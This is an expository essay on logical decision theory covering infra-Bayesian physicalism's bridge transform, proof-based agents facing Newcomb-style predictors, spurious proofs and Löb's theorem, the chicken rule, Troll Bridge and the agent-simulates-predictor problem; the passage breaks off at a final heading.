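Chalmers's account and functional decision theory both compare a predictor with the agent it predicts. Infra-Bayesian physicalism, which Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel published in late 2021, starts from the whole universe and defines which programs the universe is running. Roughly, a universe runs a program if the universe's physical state would look different if the program's output were different.

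Kosoy and Appel developed the theory for another purpose, to connect physics, which describes the world from no particular point of view, with an agent's evidence, which is what it observes from one place. Kosoy explained to Filan in *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* that their agent searches a physical description of the universe for places where its own source code is running, and expects to observe whatever inputs the code receives there. The agent therefore needs a criterion for when code is running.

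Filan asked whether the theory could detect when another player reasons about a program's code without executing it. Kosoy saw a connection but doubted it was important, because an earlier part of the theory already handled environments that contain predictors. She did not say whether such reasoning counts as running the program. The theory's definition gives an answer, but it depends on what one already believes about the reasoning.

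### Beliefs about programs and physics

The theory uses two sets. Γ (gamma) contains every possible assignment of outputs to programs. If there is one program that returns 1 or 2, Γ has two members, and if there are two such programs, it has four. Only one assignment is mathematically correct, but someone who hasn't worked out what the programs return has to consider the others too. Φ (phi) contains the possible physical states, such as "the box is full" and "the box is empty". A state can also describe the whole history of a universe.

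Γ even assigns outputs to programs that never halt, such as an unlimited search for a proof that doesn't exist. Kosoy considers this harmless because no physical evidence could contradict the invented output.

A hypothesis is a joint belief about both sets. For example, someone who types a program into a computer may not know what it will return, but can be confident that the screen will show whatever it returns. In ordinary Bayesian reasoning, such a belief would be a single probability distribution over pairs of an assignment and a state. Kosoy and Appel instead use a set of distributions, which lets them represent Knightian uncertainty, meaning uncertainty that can't be given a definite probability. Someone with complete Knightian uncertainty about A's output allows every distribution, from certainty that A returns 1 to certainty that it returns 2.

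An infra-Bayesian agent judges each option by its expected value under the worst distribution in the set. Suppose one bet pays $10 if A returns 1 and nothing otherwise, while another pays $4 either way. An agent who thinks both outputs are equally likely values the first bet at $5 and prefers it. An agent with complete Knightian uncertainty takes the $4, because the first bet is worth $0 under the worst distribution.

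For technical reasons, the probabilities in a distribution may add up to less than 1. Kosoy and Appel call such distributions "contributions". A hypothesis Θ (theta) is a set of contributions that contains every mixture and limit of its members, and every contribution you can get by lowering their probabilities.

### The bridge transform

The bridge transform turns a hypothesis about pairs (y, x), where y is an assignment and x is a physical state, into beliefs about triples (y, α, x). Here α is the set of assignments that the physical state does not rule out. If every assignment in α gives A the same output, that output is physically manifest, and the universe is running A. Otherwise, the physical state does not determine what A returns.

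A contribution ω on these triples belongs to the transform Br(Θ) if it meets two conditions:

1. ω gives positive probability only to triples in which y is a member of α.
2. For every function s from Γ to Γ, pr χ (s × id)∗ ω ∈ Θ.

The formula applies its operations from right to left. First, (s × id)∗ replaces y with s(y) in each triple and leaves α and x unchanged. Then χ discards every triple whose new assignment is not in α, and pr drops α from the rest, leaving pairs. The second condition therefore means that replacing a program's output with any other that the physical state leaves open gives a result the hypothesis still allows. Because χ can discard triples, the probabilities may add up to less than 1.

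Suppose the hypothesis allows only the pairs (1, full) and (2, empty), with complete Knightian uncertainty between them. The box is then full exactly when A returns 1. If a full box left A's output open, the triple would be (1, {1, 2}, full). Let s replace 1 with 2. Since 2 is in α = {1, 2}, χ keeps the result, which is the pair (2, full). The hypothesis rules out that pair, so the triple fails the test. The triple (1, {1}, full) passes because 2 is now outside α, so χ discards the result of the same replacement. A full box therefore reveals that A returns 1.

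Now suppose a coin toss decides whether the box is full, whatever A returns. Replacing 1 with 2 doesn't change the chance that the box is full, so α can be {1, 2} and A's output can remain open.

Kosoy and Appel also cover the cases in between. Let d be the total variation distance between the distribution of physical states if A returns 1 and the distribution if A returns 2. This is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any event. The highest probability that A's output is not manifest is then

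1 − d

A Newcomb predictor that is right 99% of the time about each choice fills the box with probability 0.99 if A takes one box and 0.01 if A takes both, so d = 0.98, and the probability that A's choice is not manifest is at most 0.02. The box would have the same chances of being full if the predictor tossed a coin 2% of the time and copied A's choice the other 98%. At an accuracy of 50.05%, above which Lewis found that causal and evidential decision theory conflict, d is only 0.001, so the probability that A's choice is not manifest could be as high as 0.999.

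### A box that a proof search fills

A proof-based predictor adds a second program, P, which searches for a proof, up to some length, that A returns 1. P returns 1 if it finds a proof and 2 otherwise, and the box is full exactly when P returns 1. Kosoy and Appel do not discuss this example, but their definition applies to it directly. The physical state here includes only the box. If it also included the agent's action, A's output would be manifest whatever the predictor did.

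Γ now has four members, written (a, p) with A's output first. Suppose the hypothesis does not restrict how the two outputs are related. A full box is then compatible with (1, 1) and (2, 1), and α can contain both, since exchanging one for the other gives a pair that the hypothesis allows. α cannot contain (1, 2) or (2, 2), because the box would then be empty. P's output is therefore manifest, but A's can remain open.

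If the hypothesis also includes that P and A agree, a full box is compatible only with (1, 1). The set {(1, 1), (2, 1)} no longer passes, because changing A's output alone gives (2, 1) with a full box, which the hypothesis now rules out. A's output is therefore manifest, even if P found a five-line proof and nothing in the predictor carried out A's steps.

A general theorem by Kosoy and Appel confirms this result. If a program's output is a function of the other programs' outputs, one can leave that program out of Γ, apply the bridge transform, and then work out the omitted program's output. Leaving out P gives the original example, in which the box is full exactly when A returns 1.

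Full agreement is a strong assumption for a proof search. Someone who trusts P's formal system can be sure that P returns 1 only if A does, but A might return 1 even when no proof of this is short enough for P to find. This leaves three possible assignments: (1, 1), (1, 2) and (2, 2). The table shows what each hypothesis makes manifest when α is as large as the definition allows.

| Link between P and A in the hypothesis | Box full | Box empty |
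|---|---|---|
| None | P returns 1, A open | P returns 2, A open |
| P returns 1 only if A does | P and A both return 1 | P returns 2, A open |
| P and A always agree | P and A both return 1 | P and A both return 2 |

When the search is sound but limited, a successful prediction makes A's output manifest, but a failed search doesn't necessarily do so. A predictor whose simulation always finishes would be in the bottom row.

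Under this test, as under the functional tests, a predictor can run A without sharing its causal structure. But this test applies to one output at a time. If A is the agent that plays chess against itself before making an unrelated choice, a proof that skips the games makes the choice manifest but may not make the results of the games manifest.

The theory doesn't count copies, either. Kosoy told Filan that two servers in separate rooms might seem to be two copies of a program, but that it is much less clear how many copies there are when one computer calculates every byte twice to catch errors. On her view, the universe either runs a program on a given input or doesn't. In an ordinary Newcomb problem, the agent already makes A's output manifest, so the predictor cannot add a second instance. Applying the test to the predictor alone requires leaving the agent out of the physical state, as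 in the example.

### Why ordinary probabilities are not enough

Kosoy has remarked that if hypotheses were single probability distributions, the bridge transform would make more or less every program count as always running. In the coin-toss box, suppose such a distribution gives A a 50% chance of returning 1, and suppose there were a 10% chance that A returns 2 without its output being manifest. Let s replace 2 with 1 and leave 1 alone. In that 10% of cases, α contains 1, so the replacement is kept. A would then return 1 with probability 60%, but the hypothesis allows only 50%. Any chance above zero would exceed the limit in the same way. As long as the probabilities add up to 1, A therefore counts as running, even though only the coin affects the box.

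With complete Knightian uncertainty, the hypothesis allows every probability that A returns 1, so the replacement causes no conflict. If a hypothesis instead allows only the assignment in which A returns 1, that output is manifest in every physical state. In Kosoy's example, the universe always counts as running 2 + 2.

The verdict therefore depends on what the person applying the test knows. The predictor could be the same machine doing the same search in all three rows of the table, with only the hypothesis differing. Any fact that a hypothesis includes counts as manifest. If a coin toss decides the box's contents and one is sure that P and A agree, α can be {(1, 1), (2, 2)}. The agreement is then manifest, although neither output is.

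Kosoy and Appel consider the objection that manifest facts are merely subjective. They answer that an agent who has learned a fact is part of the universe, so the physical state now records the fact. Anyone who knows that this agent is rational and has learned the fact should then agree that the fact is manifest. Kosoy and Appel suggest that manifest facts may be objective in this sense, but they have not proved a theorem about it.

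Even if the answer works for the universe as a whole, it is weaker when applied to the predictor alone. A full box might reveal A's output only to an observer who knows that P's formal system is sound. The universe would then contain all the information needed to determine what A returns, but part of that information would be in the observer's head and not in the predictor.

### Programs that might always be running

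The bridge transform can establish that a program is running but never that it isn't. When a coin toss fills the box, α can be {1, 2}, but the definition also allows {1}, because a smaller α only makes the replacements discard more triples. *Interpreting Quantum Mechanics in Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* notes that the highest probability that an agent is instantiated with a given history is therefore always 1. The post instead uses the highest probability that the agent is *not* instantiated, which is more informative.

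Kosoy accepts this because a more detailed description of the world might always reveal more. Suppose the predictor tosses a coin. After heads, it fills the box if A returns 1, and after tails, it fills the box if A returns 2. The box is full half the time whatever A returns, so a state that describes only the box reveals nothing about A. A state that also records the coin makes A's output manifest. There could be details like the coin at any level of description, so one can never be certain that a program isn't running.

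This awkwardly limits what agents can want. If an agent that prepares for the worst case would prefer some program not to run, it has to assume the program is already running, so the preference can't affect its choices. Kosoy and Appel therefore require that an agent's loss function, which measures how bad an outcome is, never increase when more programs run, so no outcome can be worse for the agent than one where no programs run. Filan illustrated this monotonicity requirement with two programs, a happy person living a fun life and an unfortunate person who wishes not to exist. The agent cannot want the first to run and the second not to.

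Kosoy called the requirement the weirdest and most controversial part of the framework. She and Appel suggested that humans might not be perfect physicalists, or that one might have to accept the odd consequences.

Marcus Ogren's *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2025), for which Kosoy supplied the mathematics, removes the requirement by using a different transform, the conservative bridge transform. It starts only from the contributions in which α is as large as possible, then adds whatever is needed to make the result a consistent set of beliefs. When a coin toss fills the box, only {1, 2} remains, so A is definitely not running. In the table, "open" likewise now means that the program isn't running. Because an agent can now sometimes be sure that a program isn't running, it can want the program not to run.

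A drawback of the conservative transform is that learning something can add possibilities instead of only removing them. Ogren gives an example with two assignments and a single physical state. Under complete uncertainty, the transform rules out any connection between programs and physics. But learning that the first assignment is correct makes that assignment manifest, which the earlier result had excluded. With the original transform, a more specific hypothesis never adds possibilities. Kosoy and Appel had considered a similar change in 2021 and expected it to interfere with learning. Ogren now regards the lack of a theory of learning for these agents as the biggest gap in the framework.

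In both versions, the predictor's full box reveals A's output if P returns 1 only when A does. The versions differ on cases where the box does not reveal A's output, which the original transform treats as undecided.

### Whether Γ captures what it is to run a program

Γ records only what programs return, not how they compute it, so the test requires little. In one of Ogren's examples, the universe is running the calculation 7 × 9 if anyone enters it into a working calculator, does it in their head, or arranges 63 objects in a 7 by 9 grid. Someone who thinks that running a program means going through something like its steps will not accept that a grid of objects multiplies. The definition is more plausible as an account of when the physical world depends on a program's output, which may be all that a decision theorist needs.

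One critic wrote that he could not connect Γ with any view he understood of when a physical process reflects a program. To take the theory seriously, he thought, he would have to believe that the universe contains an assignment of outputs to programs in addition to its physical state. He still called it a plausible guess. Kosoy replied that she judges a philosophical claim by whether one can build an elegant, coherent mathematical theory around it that meets reasonable requirements and fits well with other theories. By that standard, it matters that there are two transforms, because each meets a requirement that the other fails.

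*Interpreting Quantum Mechanics in Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* describes the definition's second condition as not fully principled, because it covers every function s from Γ to Γ, including functions that scramble the outputs of many programs at once. The post's results might survive a change in the definition, since they mainly require that, for any two assignments, some function turns the first into the second. The example with P and A might survive too, since each step relies on a single replacement.

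The theory also has to take the link between P and A from the hypothesis. Kosoy recommends starting with a prior that favours simple hypotheses and includes many possible links between programs and physics, then using evidence to narrow them down. A long record of boxes that matched A's choices would favour hypotheses in which P and A agree, while a proof that they agree would rule out the others without that record.

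## How a choice is linked to a predictor that only proves things about it

An agent that can read the code of the world around it may be able to prove the link between itself and the predictor, rather than take it from a hypothesis, and then choose on the basis of that proof.

Vladimir Slepnev described such an agent in *What a reduction of “could” could look like* (2010). The world is a program U that takes no input and returns a payoff. U contains the agent, a program A, and A can read the source code of both. A program like U is a world program. Here is Newcomb's problem in this form, where A returns 1 to take the opaque box alone and 2 to take both boxes:

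```
def U():
    opaque = 1000000 if A() == 1 else 0
    if A() == 1: return opaque
    else: return 1000 + opaque
```

U runs A twice. The first run is the predictor's simulation, and the second is the agent's own choice.

A goes through all proofs up to some fixed length, looking for theorems of the form

A = a → U = u

which means that if A returns a, then U returns u. It then returns the act with the largest payoff it has found. Two such theorems have short proofs here:

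1. A = 1 → U = 1,000,000. If A returns 1, the first line fills the opaque box and the second returns its contents.
2. A = 2 → U = 1,000. If A returns 2, the opaque box stays empty and U returns the contents of both boxes.

A therefore takes one box and gets the million. Both proofs rely only on the code of U and the fact that a deterministic program returns the same value each time it runs, so neither requires analyzing A's code. The causal theorist also considers payoffs of $0 and $1,001,000, but these would require the two runs to give different results.

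A returns only one value, so one of the theorems has a false premise and would be true whatever its conclusion. But A acts on the theorem with the largest payoff, which makes that theorem's premise true. Slepnev presents this as an account of what it means for a deterministic program to be able to act otherwise. A can work out what two-boxing would lead to as long as it doesn't know that it won't two-box.

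A commenter on Slepnev's post explained why A can't use a false premise to prove that two-boxing pays a billion dollars, as long as its formal system is sound and its limit on proof length is high enough. Suppose A proved two different payoffs for the same act. Together they would imply that A does not take that act. If the limit left room for a few more lines, A could then prove that the act pays any amount. It would take the act to get an enormous payoff, so its formal system would have proved a falsehood, which a sound system cannot do.

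The world program doesn't have to call the agent by name or contain its code. In the same discussion, another commenter considered a version in which U calls two other programs that A can prove equivalent to itself, and A still reaches the same decision.

Yudkowsky and Soares left open how to draw a diagram of everything that depends on an agent's decision function. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) points out that such a diagram would have to identify copies of the agent's algorithm even if they were disguised or written in another programming language. A proof search needs no such diagram, because a copy affects the choice through whatever theorems the agent can prove about it. But connections that the agent's formal system cannot prove have no effect on the choice.

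### Replacing the simulation with a proof search

Now suppose the predictor is a program P that never runs A. P goes through all PA proofs in order of length until it finds a proof that A returns 1 or a proof that A returns 2. It then returns the number A was proved to return.

```
def U():
    opaque = 1000000 if P() == 1 else 0
    if A() == 1: return opaque
    else: return 1000 + opaque
```

The code of U no longer guarantees that the prediction matches the choice. To recover the two theorems, the agent must prove that P returns whatever A returns. This involves two implications for each act. For one-boxing, they are:

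- A = 1 → □(A = 1). If the agent takes one box, PA can prove it.
- □(A = 1) → A = 1. If PA proves that the agent takes one box, it does.

The first implication needs no extra assumption, since PA proves the output of every program that halts. PA can itself prove this general fact, so the agent can use the implication without knowing what it will return.

The second implication requires trust in PA. By Löb's theorem, PA proves □(A = 1) → A = 1 only if it also proves A = 1, and the same holds for the corresponding implication for two-boxing. If PA proved both implications, it would prove that A returns 1 and also that A returns 2. So an agent that reasons in PA can't establish that a PA-based predictor will be right whichever act the agent takes.

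Both acts matter even when the agent is considering only one. If A returns 1, PA has a proof of this, but P might first find a proof that A returns 2. To rule that out, the agent has to know that if PA proves that A returns 2, then A does return 2.

An agent that can prove it halts needs to trust only that PA is consistent. If PA proved that A returns 1 when it actually returns 2, A's execution trace would give a PA proof that A returns 2, so PA would be inconsistent. PA+1 rules this out, so it can prove the second implication for both acts. The argument needs a proof that A halts, because if A ran forever, no trace would contradict the false proof.

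Prediction by proof therefore requires the agent to have a proof that it halts and to trust the predictor's logic. With simulation, where U calls A twice, the two theorems about payoffs hold without either requirement. If the predictor limits the length of the proofs it considers, the agent must also show that it halts soon enough for a proof of what it chooses to fit within the limit.

Some predictors search only for a proof of one-boxing and leave the box empty if they find none. The agent can then show, without trusting PA, that one-boxing fills the box, provided the proof fits within the limit. It must still trust PA to show that two-boxing leaves the box empty. The empty box is also weaker evidence of what the agent does because, as Duclaux and colleagues stress, failing to prove a statement is different from proving its negation.

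Trust in the predictor can also protect an agent from threats. In an example from Soares and Fallenstein, a researcher who has the source code of a wealthy AI trader can release a virus that will cost the trader $150 million unless it pays $100 million. The virus would also hurt the researcher, who releases it only if confident that the trader will pay. Their agent checks the best outcome first, proves that refusing leads to no threat, and so refuses. Soares and Fallenstein assume that the researcher's prediction contains an instance of the agent. If the researcher instead looks for a PA proof that the agent would pay, the agent must show that PA has no such proof if it would refuse, which again requires trusting PA.

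### An agent that trusts the predictor's axioms

ZFC, the standard set theory, proves that PA is sound, so an agent that reasons in ZFC can give short proofs of both implications.

**Lemma.** Suppose A returns 1 or 2, and ZFC has a short proof that it does so within T steps. Then ZFC has a short proof that

A = 1 ↔ □(A = 1)

The right-to-left direction of A = 1 ↔ □(A = 1) follows from PA's soundness for the sentence A = 1. The left-to-right direction holds because PA can check the trace of any program that halts within T steps. The ZFC proof establishes this for all T and then substitutes a particular number, so it is short whenever T is short to write. The same argument shows that A = 2 ↔ □(A = 2).

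Now let P search PA proofs as before, and let the agent make up to four passes through all ZFC proofs of at most N symbols. On the first pass, it looks for a proof that taking one box leads to $1,001,000 or a proof that taking both boxes does. On the later passes, it does the same for $1,000,000, then $1,000, then $0. As soon as it finds a proof, it performs the act that the proof is about. If all four passes fail, it takes both boxes.

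This agent might run for something like 100^N steps, but that number takes only about log N symbols to write as a power, so the lemma applies. If N is large enough, the agent takes one box and finds it full:

1. By the lemma, ZFC has short proofs that P returns whatever A returns. It therefore also has short proofs that A = 1 → U = 1,000,000 and A = 2 → U = 1,000.
2. The first pass finds nothing. If it found a proof that some act leads to $1,001,000, A would take that act, and the trace would give a ZFC proof that it does. ZFC would then prove that U returns $1,001,000 and, by line 1, that U returns something else. So if ZFC is consistent, there is no such proof.
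3. On the second pass, the same reasoning rules out a proof that two-boxing leads to $1,000,000. But the proof that one-boxing does is only about log N symbols long, apart from a fixed amount, so it fits within N symbols once N is large. A finds it and returns 1.
4. A has now halted, so its trace gives a PA proof that it returns 1. If PA is consistent, it has no proof that A returns 2, so P returns 1 and the box is full.

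The agent relies on PA being sound, but the predictor doesn't have to assume anything about ZFC. Although PA can't even prove that ZFC is consistent, it can verify each step of a program that searches through ZFC proofs.

The predictor needs to consider very long proofs. Suppose ZFC had a proof that A returns 1 that was slightly shorter than N symbols. A few more lines would prove that A doesn't return 2, and therefore that two-boxing "leads to" $1,001,000. The agent would find this on its first pass and take both boxes, contradicting the proof. ZFC therefore has no such proof, and since ZFC can reproduce PA's proofs, P has to search roughly as far as the agent's own limit or further. The predictor in this case has weaker axioms than the agent but no limit on its search. If the agent has the weaker axioms instead, it can end up taking both boxes.

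An agent of this kind treats a proof-based prediction differently from something that only correlates with its choice. If U filled the box because its code recorded that the agent was Scottish, the agent would prove that two-boxing pays $1,000 more and take both boxes. With P, it proves that one-boxing pays more. Yudkowsky and Soares wanted to draw this distinction, and here it follows from the theorems, without a separate judgement about whether the predictor has modelled the agent.

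However, the distinction depends on what the agent can prove. An agent with weaker axioms could face the same predictor, equally reliable, and be unable to prove the link. Soares and Fallenstein mention this limitation of their own agent, which uses PA and might fail to find the proofs it needs if others in its environment are searching for proofs about it.

### Spurious proofs

If an agent will not take some act, every statement of the form "if I take it, the payoff is u" is true, and some of these statements may also be provable. A proof of such a statement is spurious if it works only because the agent won't take the act. A spurious proof can lead the agent to reject the best option.

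Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, illustrate this with a choice between a $5 bill and a $10 bill. The world program returns 5 if the agent takes the $5 and 10 if it takes the $10. The agent looks for a proof of a sentence of the form

(A = 5 → U = x) ∧ (A = 10 → U = y)

where x and y can each be 0, 5 or 10. If it finds a proof with x greater than y, it takes the $5. Otherwise, it takes the $10 by default. One would expect it to end up with $10, since the $5 bill is plainly worth less. But if the agent searches for long enough, it always takes the $5. To see why, let S be the sentence

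(A = 5 → U = 5) ∧ (A = 10 → U = 0)

1. Suppose S has a proof. The agent finds it, or finds another proof in which x is greater than y, and takes the $5.
2. U then returns 5, so the first half of S is true. The agent doesn't take the $10, so the second half has a false premise and is true as well.
3. PA can carry out this reasoning, so it proves □S → S.
4. By Löb's theorem, PA proves S. The agent finds a proof and takes the $5.

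S is true, and every step of its proof is valid. The agent also can't correct the mistake by thinking longer, because its own choice makes S true. Agents that use conditional probabilities face a related difficulty. If an agent is certain that it won't take the $10, the probability of any payoff given that it takes it is 0/0, which is undefined.

Slepnev's original agent has some protection against spurious proofs because it compares all the payoffs it can prove within its limit. If it found a spurious proof that taking the $10 bill pays 0, this would contradict the ordinary proof that it pays 10, and the agent could use the contradiction to prove enormous payoffs for taking the $10. This protection works only if the ordinary proof fits within the limit.

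*An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* (Slepnev, 2012) shows how a spurious proof can be easier to find than the ordinary one. Slepnev's agents were meant to formalise updateless decision theory (UDT), which chooses a whole policy in advance instead of one act at a time. If the world program does a long calculation before it pays out the $10, the ordinary proof has to cover that calculation. A spurious proof can leave it out because it relies on the agent never getting that far. An agent that looks for short proofs first may therefore find the spurious one. If the long calculation ended in a payoff of 0 instead of 10, the same spurious proof could lead the agent to the right choice for the wrong reason.

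The same post describes an agent that checks a proof supplied by someone else and acts on it if it is valid. By an argument like the one above, the supplier can find a valid proof that taking the $5 is best, and the agent then takes the $5. So checking that a proof is valid does not make it safe to act on.

Spurious proofs also make this method unreliable for evaluating other programs' choices. Soares and Fallenstein consider a program that always returns "Low", in a world where the payoff is 3 for "High", 2 for "Med" and 1 for "Low". PA proves that the program never returns "Med", so it also proves that if the program returns "Med", the payoff is 3. An adviser who looks for the act with the highest provable payoff might therefore recommend "Med". Soares and Fallenstein ask whether such a program, which they liken to a rock with "Low" written on it, should count as an agent.

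### A rule against predicting one's own choice

Vladimir Nesov proposed a remedy, which Slepnev used in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* (2011). The agent there has an oracle, an imaginary device that correctly answers whether any given sentence is provable in the agent's formal system. It proceeds in three steps:

1. If the system proves that the agent will not take some act, take that act immediately.
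2. Otherwise, find a provable payoff for each act.
3. Take the act with the highest payoff.

In the first step, which Slepnev calls playing chicken with the universe, the agent takes an act if it finds a proof that it will not take it. Any such proof would therefore have a false conclusion. If the system is sound, no such proof exists, so the agent never has to act on this rule, and no act can be assigned a false payoff by way of such a proof.

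In the choice between bills, the system proves that taking the $10 pays 10. If it also proved that taking the $10 pays 0, it would prove that the agent won't take the $10, and the agent would then take it. A proof of S therefore no longer leads the agent to take the $5, so the argument from Löb's theorem fails at its first step.

No computer can contain such an oracle, but a finite version of the rule can work in simple cases. The agent finds a proof of some payoff for each act and notes the length L of the longest proof. It then searches all proofs of up to 10^L symbols for a proof that it won't take some act. If it finds one, it takes that act. If one of the original proofs was spurious, the ordinary proof of a different payoff for the same act will usually be short enough for the search to find the conflict. The method can fail if the ordinary proof is exponentially longer than the spurious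 one.

Benson-Tilsen (2014), in *UDT with Known Search Order*, studied agents that have an oracle but no separate rule. For each act, the agent goes through the possible payoffs in a fixed order and records the first one it can prove. Benson-Tilsen showed that the recorded payoff is always either the true one or the first in the order. If a false payoff is provable, it is also provable that the agent won't take the act, which makes every payoff provable, including the first.

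The order can therefore determine what the agent does. Suppose the agent tries 5 first for the $5 bill and 0 first for the $10 bill. A proof that it won't take the $10 would make it record 0 for that bill and take the $5. By Löb's theorem, such a proof exists, so the agent takes the $5.

If the agent instead starts by looking for proofs of the highest possible payoff for every act, a proof that it won't take an act would make that act look as good as possible, which has the same effect as playing chicken. Benson-Tilsen proved that no other order guarantees the best result for agents of this kind in every problem with the same acts and possible payoffs. The ZFC agent in Newcomb's problem already has this protection, because it first looks for a proof that an act yields $1,001,000.

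### What the rule costs

Benson-Tilsen was not fully satisfied with the rule, because the agent seems to sabotage its self-knowledge. It is also unclear whether an agent that could edit its own code would keep the rule.

The rule also makes the agent harder for others to predict. If a formal system proved that the agent takes one box, it would also prove that the agent doesn't take two, and an agent that plays chicken with that system would then take two. So if the system is sound, no predictor that relies on it can prove what the agent will do, however long it searches. A predictor needs axioms that the agent isn't playing chicken with or, if the agent's search has a limit, proofs longer than that limit.

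Sam Eisenstat found a problem in which the rule leads to a new kind of mistaken reasoning. *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* states it as a choice between two acts. Act 2 always yields 5. Act 1 yields 10 if PA is consistent and 0 if it isn't. The agent takes act 1 if PA proves that act 1 yields 10, and otherwise takes act 2. This agent follows the rule implicitly for act 1, because a proof that it won't take act 1 would also give a proof that act 1 yields 10.

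PA is consistent, as far as anyone knows, so act 1 seems better. But PA can reason as follows:

1. Suppose the agent takes act 1. Then PA proves that act 1 pays 10.
2. PA can check that this proof exists, so it also proves that the agent takes act 1, and therefore that the payoff is 10.
3. The payoff is 10 only if PA is consistent, so PA proves its own consistency.
4. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, PA is then inconsistent, and the payoff is 0.

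PA therefore proves that act 1 yields 0. If PA is consistent, the agent doesn't find a proof that act 1 yields 10, so it takes act 2 and gets 5.

*Troll Bridge* retells the problem as a story. A troll will blow up a bridge if the agent crosses it for a bad reason, such as a proof in an inconsistent system. Crossing safely is worth 10, being blown up is worth −10, and staying off the bridge is worth 0. The post accepts that an agent that acts only on proofs might reasonably stay off the bridge, since it can't prove that its own logic is consistent. It objects to the agent's certainty that crossing would have blown up the bridge, because the agent is reasoning as if crossing could make arithmetic inconsistent.

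One commenter thought this reasoning was sane, because an agent of this kind crosses only if it has proved its own consistency, and only an inconsistent system can do that. The reply was that, in chess, a player has to work out what a move would lead to before deciding that only a fool would make it. If the player starts by assuming that whoever makes the move is a fool, even a good move can look bad.

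The mistake is clearer when the agent uses probabilities. Suppose it gives probability 0 to anything it can refute, takes any act to which it gives probability 0, and otherwise maximises expected value. The troll blows up the bridge only if the agent crosses because it gave crossing probability 0. Let X be the statement that if the agent crosses, the bridge blows up. If X is provable, the agent expects −10 from crossing, so it would cross only because it gave crossing probability 0, and the bridge would blow up. This argument proves that X is true if it is provable, so X is provable by Löb's theorem. The agent therefore does not cross, however unlikely it thinks it is that its logic is inconsistent. It would not cross even if the value of an explosion were −0.000001, because it is certain that the bridge would blow up and so never weighs the risk.

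Experience may not help either. If the troll also punishes random crossings, an agent that learns by occasionally acting at random may cross safely for a long time, then find the proof and stop crossing. Abandoning the rule would bring back ordinary spurious proofs, which *Troll Bridge* considers much more common. The post suggests that avoiding both problems may take a full account of what would happen if an algorithm returned something different from its actual output. It also allows that the Troll Bridge problem may be too hard, leaving agents that reason logically vulnerable to arguments like this one.

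## When the agent can work out the prediction first

The ZFC agent took one box and found it full because the agent had the stronger axioms and the predictor had the longer search. The computer scientist Gary Drescher described a problem, known as "agent simulates predictor", in which these strengths are reversed. Slepnev published a formal version in 2011.

The predictor has little computing power and never runs the agent, but it knows which decision theory the agent follows and how much computing power the agent has. The agent has enough to run the predictor, so it works out what is in the opaque box before it chooses. It is then certain of the contents whichever act it considers, so taking both boxes always pays $1,000 more. The predictor can work this out from what it knows about the agent, so it leaves the box empty, and the agent gets $1,000. A program that always returned "one box"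 would have got $1 million from the same predictor.

### A correct prediction without dependence

The world program U is the same as in the previous section, so the opaque box is full exactly when the predictor P returns 1. P now searches ZFC proofs of at most N symbols for one showing that A takes one box or that A takes both. If it finds neither, it returns 2 and the opaque box stays empty. The agent A uses an oracle to search all PA proofs. As before, it makes up to four passes, from the highest payoff to the lowest, and acts on the first proof it finds.

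ZFC can establish what this agent does:

1. P's search is finite, so PA proves what P returns, if only by writing out the trace.
2. Suppose P returns 1. PA then proves that the box is full and that two-boxing leads to $1,001,000, so the agent's first pass succeeds. It can't succeed with a proof that one-boxing leads to $1,001,000, because the agent would then take one box and get only $1,000,000, and PA would have proved a falsehood. The agent therefore takes both boxes.
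3. Suppose P returns 2. PA then proves that the box is empty and that two-boxing leads to $1,000. The first two passes fail, because the agent would act on any proof of a higher payoff and not receive it, and PA would again have proved a falsehood. For the same reason, the third pass can't find a proof that one-boxing leads to $1,000. It finds the proof about two-boxing, and the agent takes both boxes.
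4. The agent takes both boxes in either case. This argument is short, so if N is large enough, P finds it, returns 2 and leaves the box empty.

P reaches its prediction without following the agent's unbounded search. It doesn't need to have its own output in advance, because the argument covers both possible outputs.

The prediction is correct, and everything the agent proves is true. PA proves that two-boxing leads to $1,000 and that one-boxing leads to $0. PA derives the second theorem from the trace of P's search, without first proving that the agent won't take one box. Playing chicken with the universe therefore would not remove the theorem, even though its proof resembles a spurious one. The agent looks for a way the prediction depends on its choice and finds none, although P reached the prediction by reasoning about that choice.

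### Whether trust in the predictor would help

One can defend the agent's decision, because PA cannot prove that ZFC is consistent. For all the agent can prove, P might have proved something false. Perhaps an agent with no reason to trust a prediction should take both boxes.

*Agent Simulates Predictor using Second-Level Oracles* gives a version in which the agent knows more. The agent reasons in PA plus every true statement of the form "all numbers n have property F", where a computer could check F for any single n. A system's consistency can be stated in this form, as the claim that no number codes a proof of a contradiction, so if ZFC is consistent, the agent has that fact as an axiom. The agent still takes both boxes, and the predictor, which now has an oracle for ZFC, still predicts this. The agent lacks the stronger assumption that ZFC is right about what the agent will do.

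Even that assumption would not help an agent that can still trace P's whole search. Suppose the agent's system is sound and proves that ZFC is sound.

- If P had found a proof that the agent takes both boxes, the agent could prove that it takes both. "If I take one box, I get $1,001,000" would then have a provably false premise, so the agent would prove it and take one box.
- If P had found a proof that the agent takes one box, the agent could prove that the box is full, and would take both.

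Either way, ZFC would have proved a falsehood, so P finds no proof and leaves the box empty by default. The agent traces the failed search and takes both boxes.

| Agent | Predictor | Agent's choice | Opaque box |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZFC, limited search | PA, unlimited search | One box | Full, by proof |
| PA, unlimited search | ZFC, limited search | Both boxes | Empty, by proof |
| System that proves ZFC sound, unlimited search | ZFC, limited search | Both boxes | Empty, by default |

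So the agent's distrust does not fully explain its loss. The agent in the top row does well partly because it cannot work out what P returns before it has to choose.

### A predictor that runs the agent

A predictor P that simulates the agent A cannot get into quite the same position, because P and A cannot both run each other to the end. Each would need more steps than the other, as with two CopyBots that have a time limit.

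Suppose the predictor simulates the agent but stops after N steps and assumes that the agent will take both boxes. An agent that runs this predictor to completion must take more than N steps, so the simulation times out and the box is empty. The agent discovers this and takes both boxes. The agent gets the same amount of money as in the ZFC case, and the prediction is again correct, but the predictor has only guessed. With proofs, P can derive the agent's choice even though the agent works out P's output before choosing.

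The agent might instead try to prove what a simulating predictor will return without running the predictor. But if the simulation always finishes, the predictor returns whatever the agent returns, so the agent would be proving its own choice in advance. An agent that plays chicken will never find such a proof if its proof system is sound.

### Deciding quickly

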